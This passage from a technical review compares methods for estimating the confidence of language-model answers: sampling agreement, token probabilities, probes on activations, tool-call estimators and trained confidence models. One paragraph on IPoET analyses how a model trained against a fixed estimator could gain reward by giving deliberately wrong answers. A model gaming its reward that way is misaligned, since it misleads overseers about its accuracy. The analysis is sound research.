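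The success of answer consistency needs qualifying because about 87% of the responses were yes-or-no judgments of a single option. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time, and ten responses can easily agree in rejecting an absurd option. However, the arithmetic questions, which have open answers, showed the same pattern.

The other qualification concerns the main summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A score that was always 0.2 too high could still have a perfect correlation. Each non-empty bin also counts equally, even if one holds thousands of responses and another holds three. This equal weighting puts P(True) at a disadvantage, because most of its scores fall in one or two bins and accuracy in the others depends largely on chance. Müller and colleagues' calibration plots and ECE results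 also favored answer consistency.

### Why training pushes token probabilities to the extremes

In the separate experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D, and the probability of the chosen letter served as the confidence score. After instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, many models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and found it in most of the model families they tested, with Mistral's models as the notable exception.

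A likely cause is the difference between predicting text and earning rewards. Suppose that on some type of question, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. A model trained to predict the answer minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 0.6. If the model instead earns one point for each right answer and chooses A with probability q, its expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at q = 1. The reward favors always choosing A, so the probability of A stops measuring the chance that A is right.

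In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested this explanation by training Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the right response, lowered the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses) made the scores less reliable. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were right, so the improved scores are partly learned confidence scores.

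Rescaling can repair some polarized scores. For example, temperature scaling with T = 5 turns confidences of 0.999 and 0.99999 into 0.80 and 0.91, which a user can separate with a threshold. But rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so if right answers are no more likely than wrong ones to score higher, the new scores will be as useless for ranking as the originals.

Müller and colleagues argue that the differences between such extreme values are mostly noise, and that a polarized model can no longer discriminate. That seems too strong as a general rule. Xie and colleagues also found scores crowded near 0 and 1, yet the average AUROC of their five models was between 0.75 and 0.81. For open-ended questions, they used a score similar to P(True), the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Their tasks mostly had short answers, and they measured ranking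 directly, which may explain why self-evaluation looked better than in Müller and colleagues' benchmark.

Self-verification can outperform token probability and still give poor confidence scores. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-verification with the average likelihood of the answer on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.36 with self-verification and 0.43 with likelihood, both worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give. For Microsoft's small Phi-2, it was about 0.21 with self-verification and 0.27 with likelihood.

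### Reasoning models differ by provider

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. In Müller and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and then gave its letter a probability near 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning, and their letter probabilities stayed spread out. Their calibration was often as good as or better than that of the base models, but their responses were much longer.

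Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause, but they had no access to the companies' training data or rewards. The DeepSeek models were smaller networks fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which fits the idea that learning to predict text preserves calibration. The Magistral result is less certain. That model often failed to stop reasoning, so the researchers cut it off after 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to answer, which may have affected its confidence.

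### Probability over a whole solution

Token probability can be measured over the whole solution as well as the final answer, which the reasoning has usually already settled. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared the average over the answer's tokens with the average over every token in the solution. They tested five models on three sets of mathematics problems, including GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The table shows the ECE for two of the models, with accuracy in brackets.

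| Estimate | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K (82%) | Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard (35%) | Qwen3 4B, GSM8K (94%) | Qwen3 4B, GSMHard (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, average | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Whole solution, average | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Whole solution, geometric mean | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

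Averaging token probabilities over the whole solution gave a lower ECE than averaging them over the answer tokens for all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that token probabilities are similar at the start of right and wrong solutions and then diverge, so many small differences add up to a useful signal.

The low ECE on easy problems is partly a coincidence, though. For the Llama model, a constant confidence of 0.8 would have an ECE of 0.02 on GSM8K and 0.45 on GSMHard, close to the results for the average over the whole solution. That average barely changed on the far harder problems. For Qwen3 4B, the ECE of the answer tokens is almost exactly the model's error rate, as it would be if the score were always 1.

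Rescaling worked well with marked examples from the same dataset, and as few as 50 brought large improvements. Ma and colleagues also used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of Platt scaling's smooth curve. It cut the ECE of Qwen3 4B's answer tokens on GSMHard from 0.30 to 0.08. For a nearly constant score, this drop may reflect only a shift toward the average accuracy.

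Corrections fitted to one dataset or model did not always help on another. A correction fitted to Llama's answers on GSM8K lowered its ECE on GSMHard by 0.21, but one fitted to its answers on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.19. Applying Qwen's GSM8K correction to Llama's answers on the same questions raised Llama's ECE by 0.46.

### Hedging in words

People often judge a speaker's confidence from words such as "probably" and "might". In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a second language model score how uncertain a response sounds. They tested 80 models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to engineering. The hedging score had better calibration and discrimination than both token probability and confidence stated as a number. They left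 out methods that need several samples, so the test doesn't show how hedging compares with agreement between samples.

The judge's ratings may also reflect more than hedging. Small models often did not follow the required format, and the judge tended to rate such responses as uncertain. Many of these responses were wrong, so the ratings raised the AUROC even though the responses expressed no doubt. The prompt also combined numeric and verbal expressions of uncertainty, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversation, where models hedge less.

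Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved all three scores in the Qwen3 family. This seems to contradict the finding that instruction tuning damages token probabilities, but the two studies measured different things. Tao and colleagues averaged their token score over the whole response, including a short explanation, while Müller and colleagues looked at a single letter. Tao and colleagues also excluded responses in the wrong format, which could affect base and tuned models differently, and they compared models before and after post-training in only one family.

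### Is agreement calibrated without special training?

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of when agreement should match accuracy. They sample 50 answers, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence in that answer. If a base model gave its main answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right only 60% of the time, it could lower its training loss by making the answer slightly less likely. Training should remove such easy improvements, which would leave the model calibrated.

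The argument depends on the model adjusting its first token according to how likely it is to reach each final answer. The argument should therefore hold for direct answers, where the question alone largely determines what the model will say. It may fail when the model has to work through a problem to find its answer, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning, which optimizes a different objective.

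More than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics largely supported these predictions. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at nearly every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and its supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than a version further trained with DPO. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, even in base models, which became underconfident.

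The last finding clashes with Müller and colleagues' result that answer consistency stays calibrated through long reasoning. The conflict may come partly from which answers each study scores. Suppose that on every question in a test, seven of ten solutions reach the right answer and the other three each reach a different wrong one. Nakkiran and colleagues score only the most common answer, which has a confidence of 0.7 and is always right, so the model is underconfident by 0.3. Müller and colleagues score every response. The right ones have a confidence of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.1, so confidence correlates perfectly with accuracy and ranks every right response above every wrong one. It is still a poor estimate of the probability that a response is right, with an ECE of 0.24.

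Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which rescales the next-token probabilities before the model samples an answer. Suppose a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The expected agreement on the most likely answer rises from 60% to 78%, although the model has learned nothing new.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fit a single temperature to a set of questions with known answers, then sampled at that temperature. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and short questions, this improved semantic entropy and the calibration and discrimination of scores based on groups of answers. It also worked better than a more complex method that learns a separate temperature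 for each token.

### Combining probability with agreement

A hybrid score might use token probability to catch errors that agreement misses, and the reverse. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested one called CoCoA, which multiplies the two kinds of uncertainty:

$$U = -\log P(s \mid x)\,\times\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(s,s_i)\big)$$

Here s is the answer to be scored, the sᵢ are M = 10 further samples, and sim measures how strongly one answer implies the other. The table gives the ECE followed by the AUROC.

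| Dataset | Stated confidence, one sample | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.18, 0.65 | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.16, 0.69 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.12, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.84 | 0.06, 0.84 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.31, 0.70 | 0.15, 0.84 | 0.17, 0.84 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.84 | 0.08, 0.79 |

CoCoA had a lower ECE than sequence probability on three of the four sets. However, it ranked answers worse on GSM8K, and any improvement in ranking on the other sets was small enough to be chance. Agreement alone, measured by the average similarity between samples, had an AUROC of 0.76 on SQuAD and 0.79 on TriviaQA, below sequence probability on both. The ECE figures depend on how the researchers converted raw scores to a 0-to-1 scale, which used the range of scores in the test data.

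These results come from one small model, but they show that agreement doesn't always perform best. Müller and colleagues did not test the plain probability of a short answer, which did well here. Another weakness of the product is that if all the samples fully agree, the second factor is 0, and so is the total uncertainty, however improbable the answer was. Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainties in high-risk uses, which would flag more answers.

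### Dropout and ensembles

Ma and colleagues also ran a direct test of Monte Carlo dropout. They kept the written solution fixed and recomputed only the probabilities of the answer's tokens in each pass. If P_t is the distribution for one token in pass t, and P̄ is the average over T passes, the disagreement is

$$\mathrm{BALD} = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(P_t)$$

where H is the entropy and BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Suppose one pass gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average distribution has an entropy of 1 bit and each pass has 0.47, so BALD is 0.53. If both passes give 0.5 and 0.5, BALD is 0, because the passes agree that the outcome is open. A fixed formula then converts BALD into a confidence score.

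Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models before any rescaling. But the researchers tuned the dropout rate for each model and dataset and didn't tune the other estimates. A fairer comparison would also let the methods that need less compute use labeled data. After isotonic regression on such data, P(True) had a lower ECE than dropout on GSMHard for four of the five models. Dropout also can't show whether the model might have reasoned its way to a different answer, because the solution stays fixed.

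There is little evidence on ensembles. Müller and colleagues excluded them because of the computing resources they need, the many ways to choose their members, and the fact that a score shared by several models doesn't measure the calibration of any one of them. The other benchmarks discussed here don't test ensembles either. Adapter ensembles, in which several small sets of added weights share one large model, would need much less training and storage, but each member must still process the text separately.

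An ensemble could in principle catch a mistake that one model repeats in every sample, if other members don't make it too. But members trained on the same text may share misconceptions, and adapters on the same base model seem especially likely to. Good results for ensembles of image classifiers therefore don't show how well ensembles of language models would work.

### Where agreement fails

Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma 3 1B answered between 40% and 65% of questions correctly on five datasets, but its semantic entropy was close to zero on all of them, so the system never switched to a larger model. These figures are rough because the tests used at most 50 questions per dataset. Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives another answer. If it gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.95, ten samples will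 all match about 60% of the time.

Questions with several right answers cause the opposite error, as in the earlier example of naming a headache drug. Wang and colleagues built a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers to measure the effect. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
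| Accuracy | 48 | 62 |
| Stated confidence | 95 | 92 |
| P(True) | 79 | 75 |
| Semantic entropy, converted to confidence | 61 | 45 |
| Answer consistency | 51 | 36 |

Answer consistency was close to accuracy on questions with one correct answer, but 26 points below accuracy on questions with six. Consistency fell more for larger models, probably because they can produce more of the valid answers. It was 15 points lower on questions with six correct answers than on those with one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 6 points lower for the 8-billion-parameter one.

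The AUROC of answer consistency fell from 0.80 on single-answer questions to 0.75 when the test mixed all four types of question, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.79 to 0.73. Consistency still ranked answers better than P(True) or stated confidence did. Wang and colleagues add up the token-based probabilities of the different sampled answers, so that having more than one good answer no longer lowers the score. This method reached 0.77 on the mixed questions, but the sum describes the question as a whole and can't show which of the answers is wrong.

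The third weak point is the grouping. Suppose four of ten sampled answers are "the US", three are "America" and three are "Canada". With correct grouping, the main answer has a consistency of 0.7. If the software treats "the US" and "America" as different, the figure drops to 0.4. If it groups all three together as North American countries, the figure rises to 1.0.

Benchmarks rely on numbers and multiple-choice options partly because they are easy to group. Müller and colleagues checked part of their pipeline by having three language models judge 10,000 stored responses to general-knowledge questions, and all three agreed on 97.7% of them. That is reassuring for structured questions, but it doesn't test the grouping of free-form answers. Müller and colleagues left out semantic entropy because when they tried to split long scientific answers into claims, they got up to hundreds per answer,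 many of them trivial, and each needed its own evaluation.

### What each method costs

A language model needs one forward pass for every token it generates, but it can process a stored text in a single pass. Processing 1,000 stored tokens takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating them, but is much faster because the computer handles them in parallel. The table gives the approximate extra computation for a 1,000-token response, ignoring the length of the question.

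| Method | Extra forward passes | Extra tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | A few | A few |
| P(True), new prompt | 1 | 1,000 |
| Monte Carlo dropout on the stored response | 5 | 5,000 |
| Ensemble of five, scoring the stored response | 4, after training all five members | 4,000 |
| Answer consistency, ten samples | 9,000, plus extracting each answer | 9,000 |
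| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 9,000, plus up to 90 comparisons of meaning | 9,000 |
| CoCoA, ten further samples | 10,000, plus ten comparisons | 10,000 |

The figure of five dropout passes comes from Ma and colleagues, who found that the entropy of the averaged distribution levels off after about five. They also cut the number of tokens to process for P(True) by 88% on average, with similar calibration, by adding the true-or-false question directly to the original response while the model's intermediate results were still in memory.

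Sampling responses in parallel can reduce the wait, but the total computation remains large. Müller and colleagues' procedure, which samples ten responses for each of four options, uses about 96,000 tokens per question at the average response length on GPQA. The relative increase can be larger when answers are short. In Mudgal's tests, a small model's ordinary answer took between 2 and 120 tokens, while taking five samples and passing uncertain questions to a larger model typically used about 640.

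## Benchmarks: confidence estimators trained on internal activations

Getting confidence scores from activations takes much less computation than repeated sampling, because the network already produces the activations when it generates an answer. If the activations carry information about whether the answer is right, a classifier can extract it from a single response. But the classifier must be trained on labeled answers, and it may fail on questions unlike those in its training set.

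### Building a probe

The recipe has five steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and store its responses.
2. Label each response right or wrong.
3. Choose a layer and a token, and record the activation vector there, usually a few thousand numbers. Some methods average over all tokens of the response instead.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the vector.
5. Test it on questions that it did not train on.

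Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, trained each comparison probe on 256 labeled responses per benchmark, chose its settings and layer using another 256, and tested it on the rest. With so few examples and so many features per example, a probe can easily fit noise. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) reports that cutting the input from 2,560 features to 250 raised AUROC on held-out medical questions from 0.63 to 0.69.

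The choice of token limits what a probe can detect. A probe at the last token of the prompt can assess only the question, because the model has not answered yet. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares that position with the last token of the answer and the token just after it. As a control, it also uses the third token of the question, before the model has processed most of the question. Performance also depends on the layer. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested every layer of six models on a multiple-choice exam. Performance was poor at the first layer, improved steadily between about 40% and 65% of the network's depth, and then leveled off.

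A probe's labels determine what it learns to predict. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes trained on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model will choose. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. The probe for the correct option was less accurate, but it still beat the model's own answers. The same method produces a safety probe when the labels mark unsafe conduct. Crude labels produce a crude confidence score. In one ACUTE experiment, a summary counts as correct when its word overlap with a reference summary reaches a fixed level, so the estimator's "confidence" is the chance of reaching that level.

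### Long reasoning in medicine, law and finance

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compares trained estimators on 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The estimators were trained on 10,000 questions from ten datasets and tested on about 52,000 questions from six other datasets, which cover mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The test therefore measures transfer to new datasets, although most of the subjects also appear in the training data.

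The researchers split each trace into chunks at phrases that signal a change of direction, such as a self-correction. Most of the hidden-state methods receive one activation vector per chunk. They differ in how they combine the vectors: some treat them as a sequence, others as a graph of connected steps. The text encoders are separate language models that read the trace as ordinary text and never see the activations. These are averages over models and datasets:

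| Estimator | Input | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own statement | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 |
| Chunk probe (PHSV) | Hidden states, one chunk at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 | 0.251 |
| TLCC-Conv | Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 | 0.222 |
| SFHS-Conv | Sequence of hidden states | 0.653 | 0.165 | 0.222 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | Simple graph of hidden states | 0.659 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
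| GNN-SR-Transformer | Detailed graph of hidden states | 0.656 | 0.175 | 0.208 |
| ETTIN | Text | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| ETTIN-HGA | Text, with chunk structure | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 |

ETTIN-HGA has the best ECE, and its AUROC is only 0.002 below that of ETTIN, which has the best. Each method's results vary by much more than that, 0.03 or 0.04, from one model to another. The table therefore gives little support to Khanmohammadi and colleagues' view that there is a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, which they base on no estimator leading on both measures.

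More surprisingly, neither winner uses the activations. Statistics of the token probabilities alone reached an AUROC of 0.639, and the best hidden-state method scored only 0.02 higher. Keeping one vector per chunk may discard too much information, so a finer record of the activations could do better. But none of the estimators was good. On a set of medical exam questions, nearly all of them gave scores that barely rose with accuracy. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out sampling methods because generating several long traces per question would have taken too much compute, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agreement between sampled answers would have beaten these estimators.

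### Deciding whether to run a tool call

A tool call is an instruction that a language model writes for another program, for example to search a database or delete a file. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, imagine a user who asks an agent to remove one file and an agent that responds with a command to erase the whole disk. Their method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), looks at how the call took shape inside the network. It applies the model's output layer to the activations of each earlier layer i, as if the network ended there:

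$$y_t^{(i)} = \arg\max\big(h_{t-1}^{(i)}\, W_{\text{out}}\big)$$

MICE obtains a preliminary text from every layer, measures how similar each one is to the final call, adds the call's token probability, and passes these 28 or 32 numbers to a classifier. The idea is that a call that emerges gradually over the later layers deserves more trust than one that appears only at the end.

The tests used three Llama models and 50 tools, with 1,500 labeled calls for training. Raw token probability had a smoothed ECE between 0.18 and 0.31. The best version of MICE, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), reduced this to 0.03 to 0.04. However, a simple histogram correction did almost as well, at 0.04 to 0.05. It replaces each raw probability with the accuracy of the training calls in the same probability bin.

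The difference appeared when the scores were used to make decisions. A correct call earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost 1 point at medium risk (a threshold of 0.5) and 9 points at high risk (a threshold of 0.9). The random forest earned significantly more than recalibrated token probability for all three models at medium risk, and for two of the three at high risk. There was no significant difference when the penalty was below 1 point, because acting almost every time is then close to the best policy.

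MICE lost its advantage on tools it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it on 49 tools and tested it on the remaining one, its utility fell to that of recalibrated token probability. This comparison slightly disadvantages MICE, because the recalibration used data from all 50 tools. Token probability was also the most important input to MICE. In a version based on logistic regression, token probability alone did about as well as token probability combined with the layer comparisons.

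ACUTE uses the activations themselves. It averages them over the tokens of the output and trains a random forest on one layer's average, again with token probability as an extra input. Another version compresses every layer to 10 or 20 numbers and combines them all. To compare decisions at many levels of risk, the researchers define a utility for an agent that trusts outputs scoring above a threshold u:

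$$\mathrm{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong, rejected}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}} + u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

A perfect estimator scores 1 at every threshold. If a model is right half the time, a constant confidence of 0.5 already averages 0.75 over all thresholds, so small differences above that level matter. The table gives smoothed ECE followed by average utility for six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

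| Estimator | Exam questions (MMLU) | Tool calls (APIGen) | Summaries (SCITLDR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.17, 0.72 | 0.22, 0.53 | 0.15, 0.66 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.07, 0.79 | 0.02, 0.78 | 0.08, 0.77 |
| ACUTE, one late layer | 0.07, 0.83 | 0.07, 0.87 | 0.08, 0.77 |
| ACUTE, 20 numbers per layer | 0.08, 0.81 | 0.06, 0.88 | 0.09, 0.78 |

On tool calls, recalibrated token probability had the lowest calibration error but clearly lower utility, because recalibration moved its scores toward the average accuracy. On summaries, ACUTE gave almost no improvement.

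ACUTE needs little labeled data and little compute. For one 12-billion-parameter model, most versions trained on 25 labeled tool calls beat recalibration with 1,000. Scoring an output with the trained forest took less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while generating a call with a larger model took about 16 seconds. The main experiments did not test whether an estimator trained on one of the three tasks works on another.

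### Borrowing calibration from the base model

BaseCal, a method from Tan and colleagues, uses the better calibration of base models and needs no right-or-wrong labels. In its direct form, the assistant generates an answer, and the confidence score is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens.

This requires a second full model. A cheaper form trains a linear map from the assistant's final-layer activations h to the activations that the base model would have had on the same text:

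$$\hat h_{\text{base}} = W h_{\text{assistant}} + b$$

The base model's output layer then turns the result into token probabilities. The success of such a simple map suggests that fine-tuning preserves much of the information needed for calibration.

Across three models and five datasets, the average ECE was 0.16 for the direct form, 0.19 for the linear map and 0.29 for stated confidence. The remaining error depended on the questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the linear map cut the ECE of token probability from 0.17 to 0.04 on TriviaQA, but only from 0.45 to 0.25 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The direct form had a lower ECE than semantic entropy in all 15 model-dataset pairs, and the linear map did in 14. That comparison is weak evidence against sampling-based estimates, because the researchers only rescaled the entropies to lie between 0 and 1, without fitting them to outcomes.

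Tan and colleagues also trained the map on one dataset and tested it on another. Its ECE hardly changed, while the ECE of temperature scaling, which unlike the map uses labels, rose by 0.09 on average. They conclude that BaseCal generalizes better. BaseCal is more stable, but temperature scaling started from a much lower error. With Llama 3.1 8B, temperature scaling averaged about 0.06 on the four question sets when it had labels from the same set, so the rise brings it to roughly 0.15. The linear map averaged 0.20 on those sets, so temperature scaling still seems to have been better calibrated, even with labels from a different dataset.

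### A full-size estimator in the training loop

In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a second full language model as the confidence estimator. It reads a question and response and predicts success from its own last hidden state, with squared error as the training loss. They compared it with RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on HotpotQA, and the right-hand columns give averages over six other datasets.

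| Source of confidence | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE | Other sets AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token probability | 0.661 | 0.360 | 0.548 | 0.327 |
| P(True) | 0.543 | 0.260 | 0.588 | 0.314 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.596 | 0.100 | 0.646 | 0.171 |
| Separate estimator | 0.757 | 0.087 | 0.724 | 0.184 |
| IPoET | 0.800 | 0.107 | 0.738 | 0.146 |

The separate estimator ranked answers much better than stated confidence did, even on unfamiliar datasets. *Beyond Binary Rewards* had found the opposite, with RLCR's ranking holding up on new datasets while the classifiers' ranking did not. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. As they trained their estimator for longer, its error on the training questions kept falling, but its Brier score on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.184 to 0.258. Training an estimator for too long will therefore make the approach look worse than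 it is.

Overfitting may explain only part of the disagreement. RLCR's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.60 in Xu and colleagues' experiment and 0.69 in the original one, which used a different base model. The estimator also didn't outperform RLCR in every test. After Llama 3.1 8B had trained on mathematics, both methods had an AUROC of 0.62 on other subjects, and RLCR was better calibrated.

IPoET (iterative policy-estimator training) uses the estimator's score s to train the model that writes the answers. Apart from formatting, the reward is y − (s − y)², which is RLCR's reward with s in place of the stated confidence c. The model trains first while the estimator stays fixed. Then the estimator trains on the model's new responses while the model stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. The model can increase its reward by writing reasoning that helps the estimator tell whether the answer is right.

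With a fixed estimator, a model can sometimes earn more reward by giving an obviously wrong answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the estimator gives it a score of s, its expected reward is 2ps − s², which is negative whenever s is more than twice p. An obviously wrong answer that scores 0 would earn a reward of 0, which is higher. Regular updates to the estimator should limit this problem by correcting such overconfidence, and the accuracy results showed no sign of widespread reward hacking. Compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy was about a point higher on HotpotQA and 0.2 points lower on mathematics, though it was 2 points lower on other subjects after the mathematics training.

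Running both models on 1,000 HotpotQA questions took 500 seconds, compared with 555 for RLCR, which has to write out its confidence analysis. However, the two-model setup requires memory for a second model of the same size.

### Knowing the answer or recognizing a hard question

An estimator can reach a high AUROC without any information about the particular answer. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones then has an AUROC of 0.81. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) treats this as a central problem for claims that models can tell what they know.

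Researchers have tried several controls for question difficulty and surface features of the text. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* samples 20 answers to each question, measures how often the model is right, and checks whether the activations predict correctness beyond that rate. A second baseline uses only word counts and text length. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses pairs of multi-step problems that are identical except that one contains a wrong intermediate result. A probe therefore can't rely on difficulty to tell them apart, but an inserted error may leave different traces from one the model makes itself.

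The most direct way to control for question difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, hidden states did little to improve predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Hidden states therefore seem to carry information about both the question's difficulty and the correctness of a particular answer, and an AUROC over mixed questions can't measure how much each contributes.

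### Directions that correspond to doubt

Braun and colleagues look for a human-readable representation of uncertainty without using correctness labels. They start from published lists of words that express doubt ("unclear", "contradictory") and certainty ("undisputed", "conclusive"). For each word, they compute the direction in an intermediate layer that would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word. Subtracting the certainty directions from the doubt directions gives four axes: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. These axes span what they call the U-Space.

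One test checked whether the model itself makes such distinctions. In one pair of prompts, a ledger and an audited statement give different opening balances for an account in the first prompt and the same balance in the second. The researchers averaged the difference in activations over twelve such pairs and translated it into vocabulary tokens. "Controversial" and "contentious" ranked near the top of almost 250,000 tokens, although neither word appeared in the prompts. Random directions produced fragments of code and mixed scripts.

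Braun and colleagues computed a confidence score by measuring how strongly the activations at the end of the reasoning point along the four axes, then multiplying this by the average next-token entropy. They tested three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, they also computed AUROC among responses of similar length.

| Estimate | Work beyond one response | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
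|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | None | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average entropy | None | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| U-Space score | Almost none | 0.711 | 0.693 |
| Supervised honesty direction | Two passes, plus labels | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Randomly perturbed weights (TokUR) | Five passes | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |

Semantic entropy needed ten samples to match the average entropy of a single response, and the U-Space score beat both. This is the closest these studies come to comparing methods at equal compute, and sampling does badly. But the U-Space score's lead over the other methods is modest. For Magistral, response length alone beat it (0.678 against 0.657) before the researchers controlled for length.

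The score reflects more than how many doubt words a trace contains. On the 77% of Gemma 4's reasoning traces that contained none of the listed doubt words, the score's length-controlled AUROC was 0.686, almost the same as on all traces.

Braun and colleagues also ran a causal test. They added a multiple λ of one axis u to the activations h as the model worked,

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda\,\lVert h\rVert\,u$$

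and the model began to hesitate over simple questions. The axes can therefore change behavior. But since the researchers built them from words of doubt, some hesitation is what anyone would expect, whether or not the model normally uses these directions to track its chance of being right. A stricter test would weaken the signal on questions that the model gets wrong and check whether it became more willing to answer them.

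### Transfer to new questions and models

Results on familiar data do little to predict how an estimator will perform in use. For *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, using training sets of constant size that differed increasingly from the test data. Their measure is 0 for random scores and 1 for scores that lead to the worst answers being rejected first. The table shows results for probes that use Llama 3.1 8B activations averaged over the response.

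| Training data | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, top layer | Long answers, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Many datasets, but not the tested one | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |

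On short answers, the middle-layer probe beat plain sequence probability only when it was trained on the same dataset it was tested on. Across all the methods and shifts Stacey and colleagues tested on two models, only one result beat sequence probability on a new dataset, and it came from a method that included sequence probability. On long answers, no method worked well outside the training data.

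The choice of layer changes the score by only 0.09 on familiar data, but on a different task it determines whether the probe is somewhat useful or worse than chance. The results also depend on how the answers are graded. The figures above use an automatic measure of factual consistency, under which the middle-layer probe kept 51% of its familiar-data score in the last setting. When a language model judged the answers instead, the probe kept 66%.

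Stacey and colleagues found that a fresh linear probe trained on each dataset could still separate right answers from wrong ones, so the activations contain information about correctness on new data too. But the direction that separates the two changes between datasets, so a probe trained on one dataset uses the wrong direction on another.

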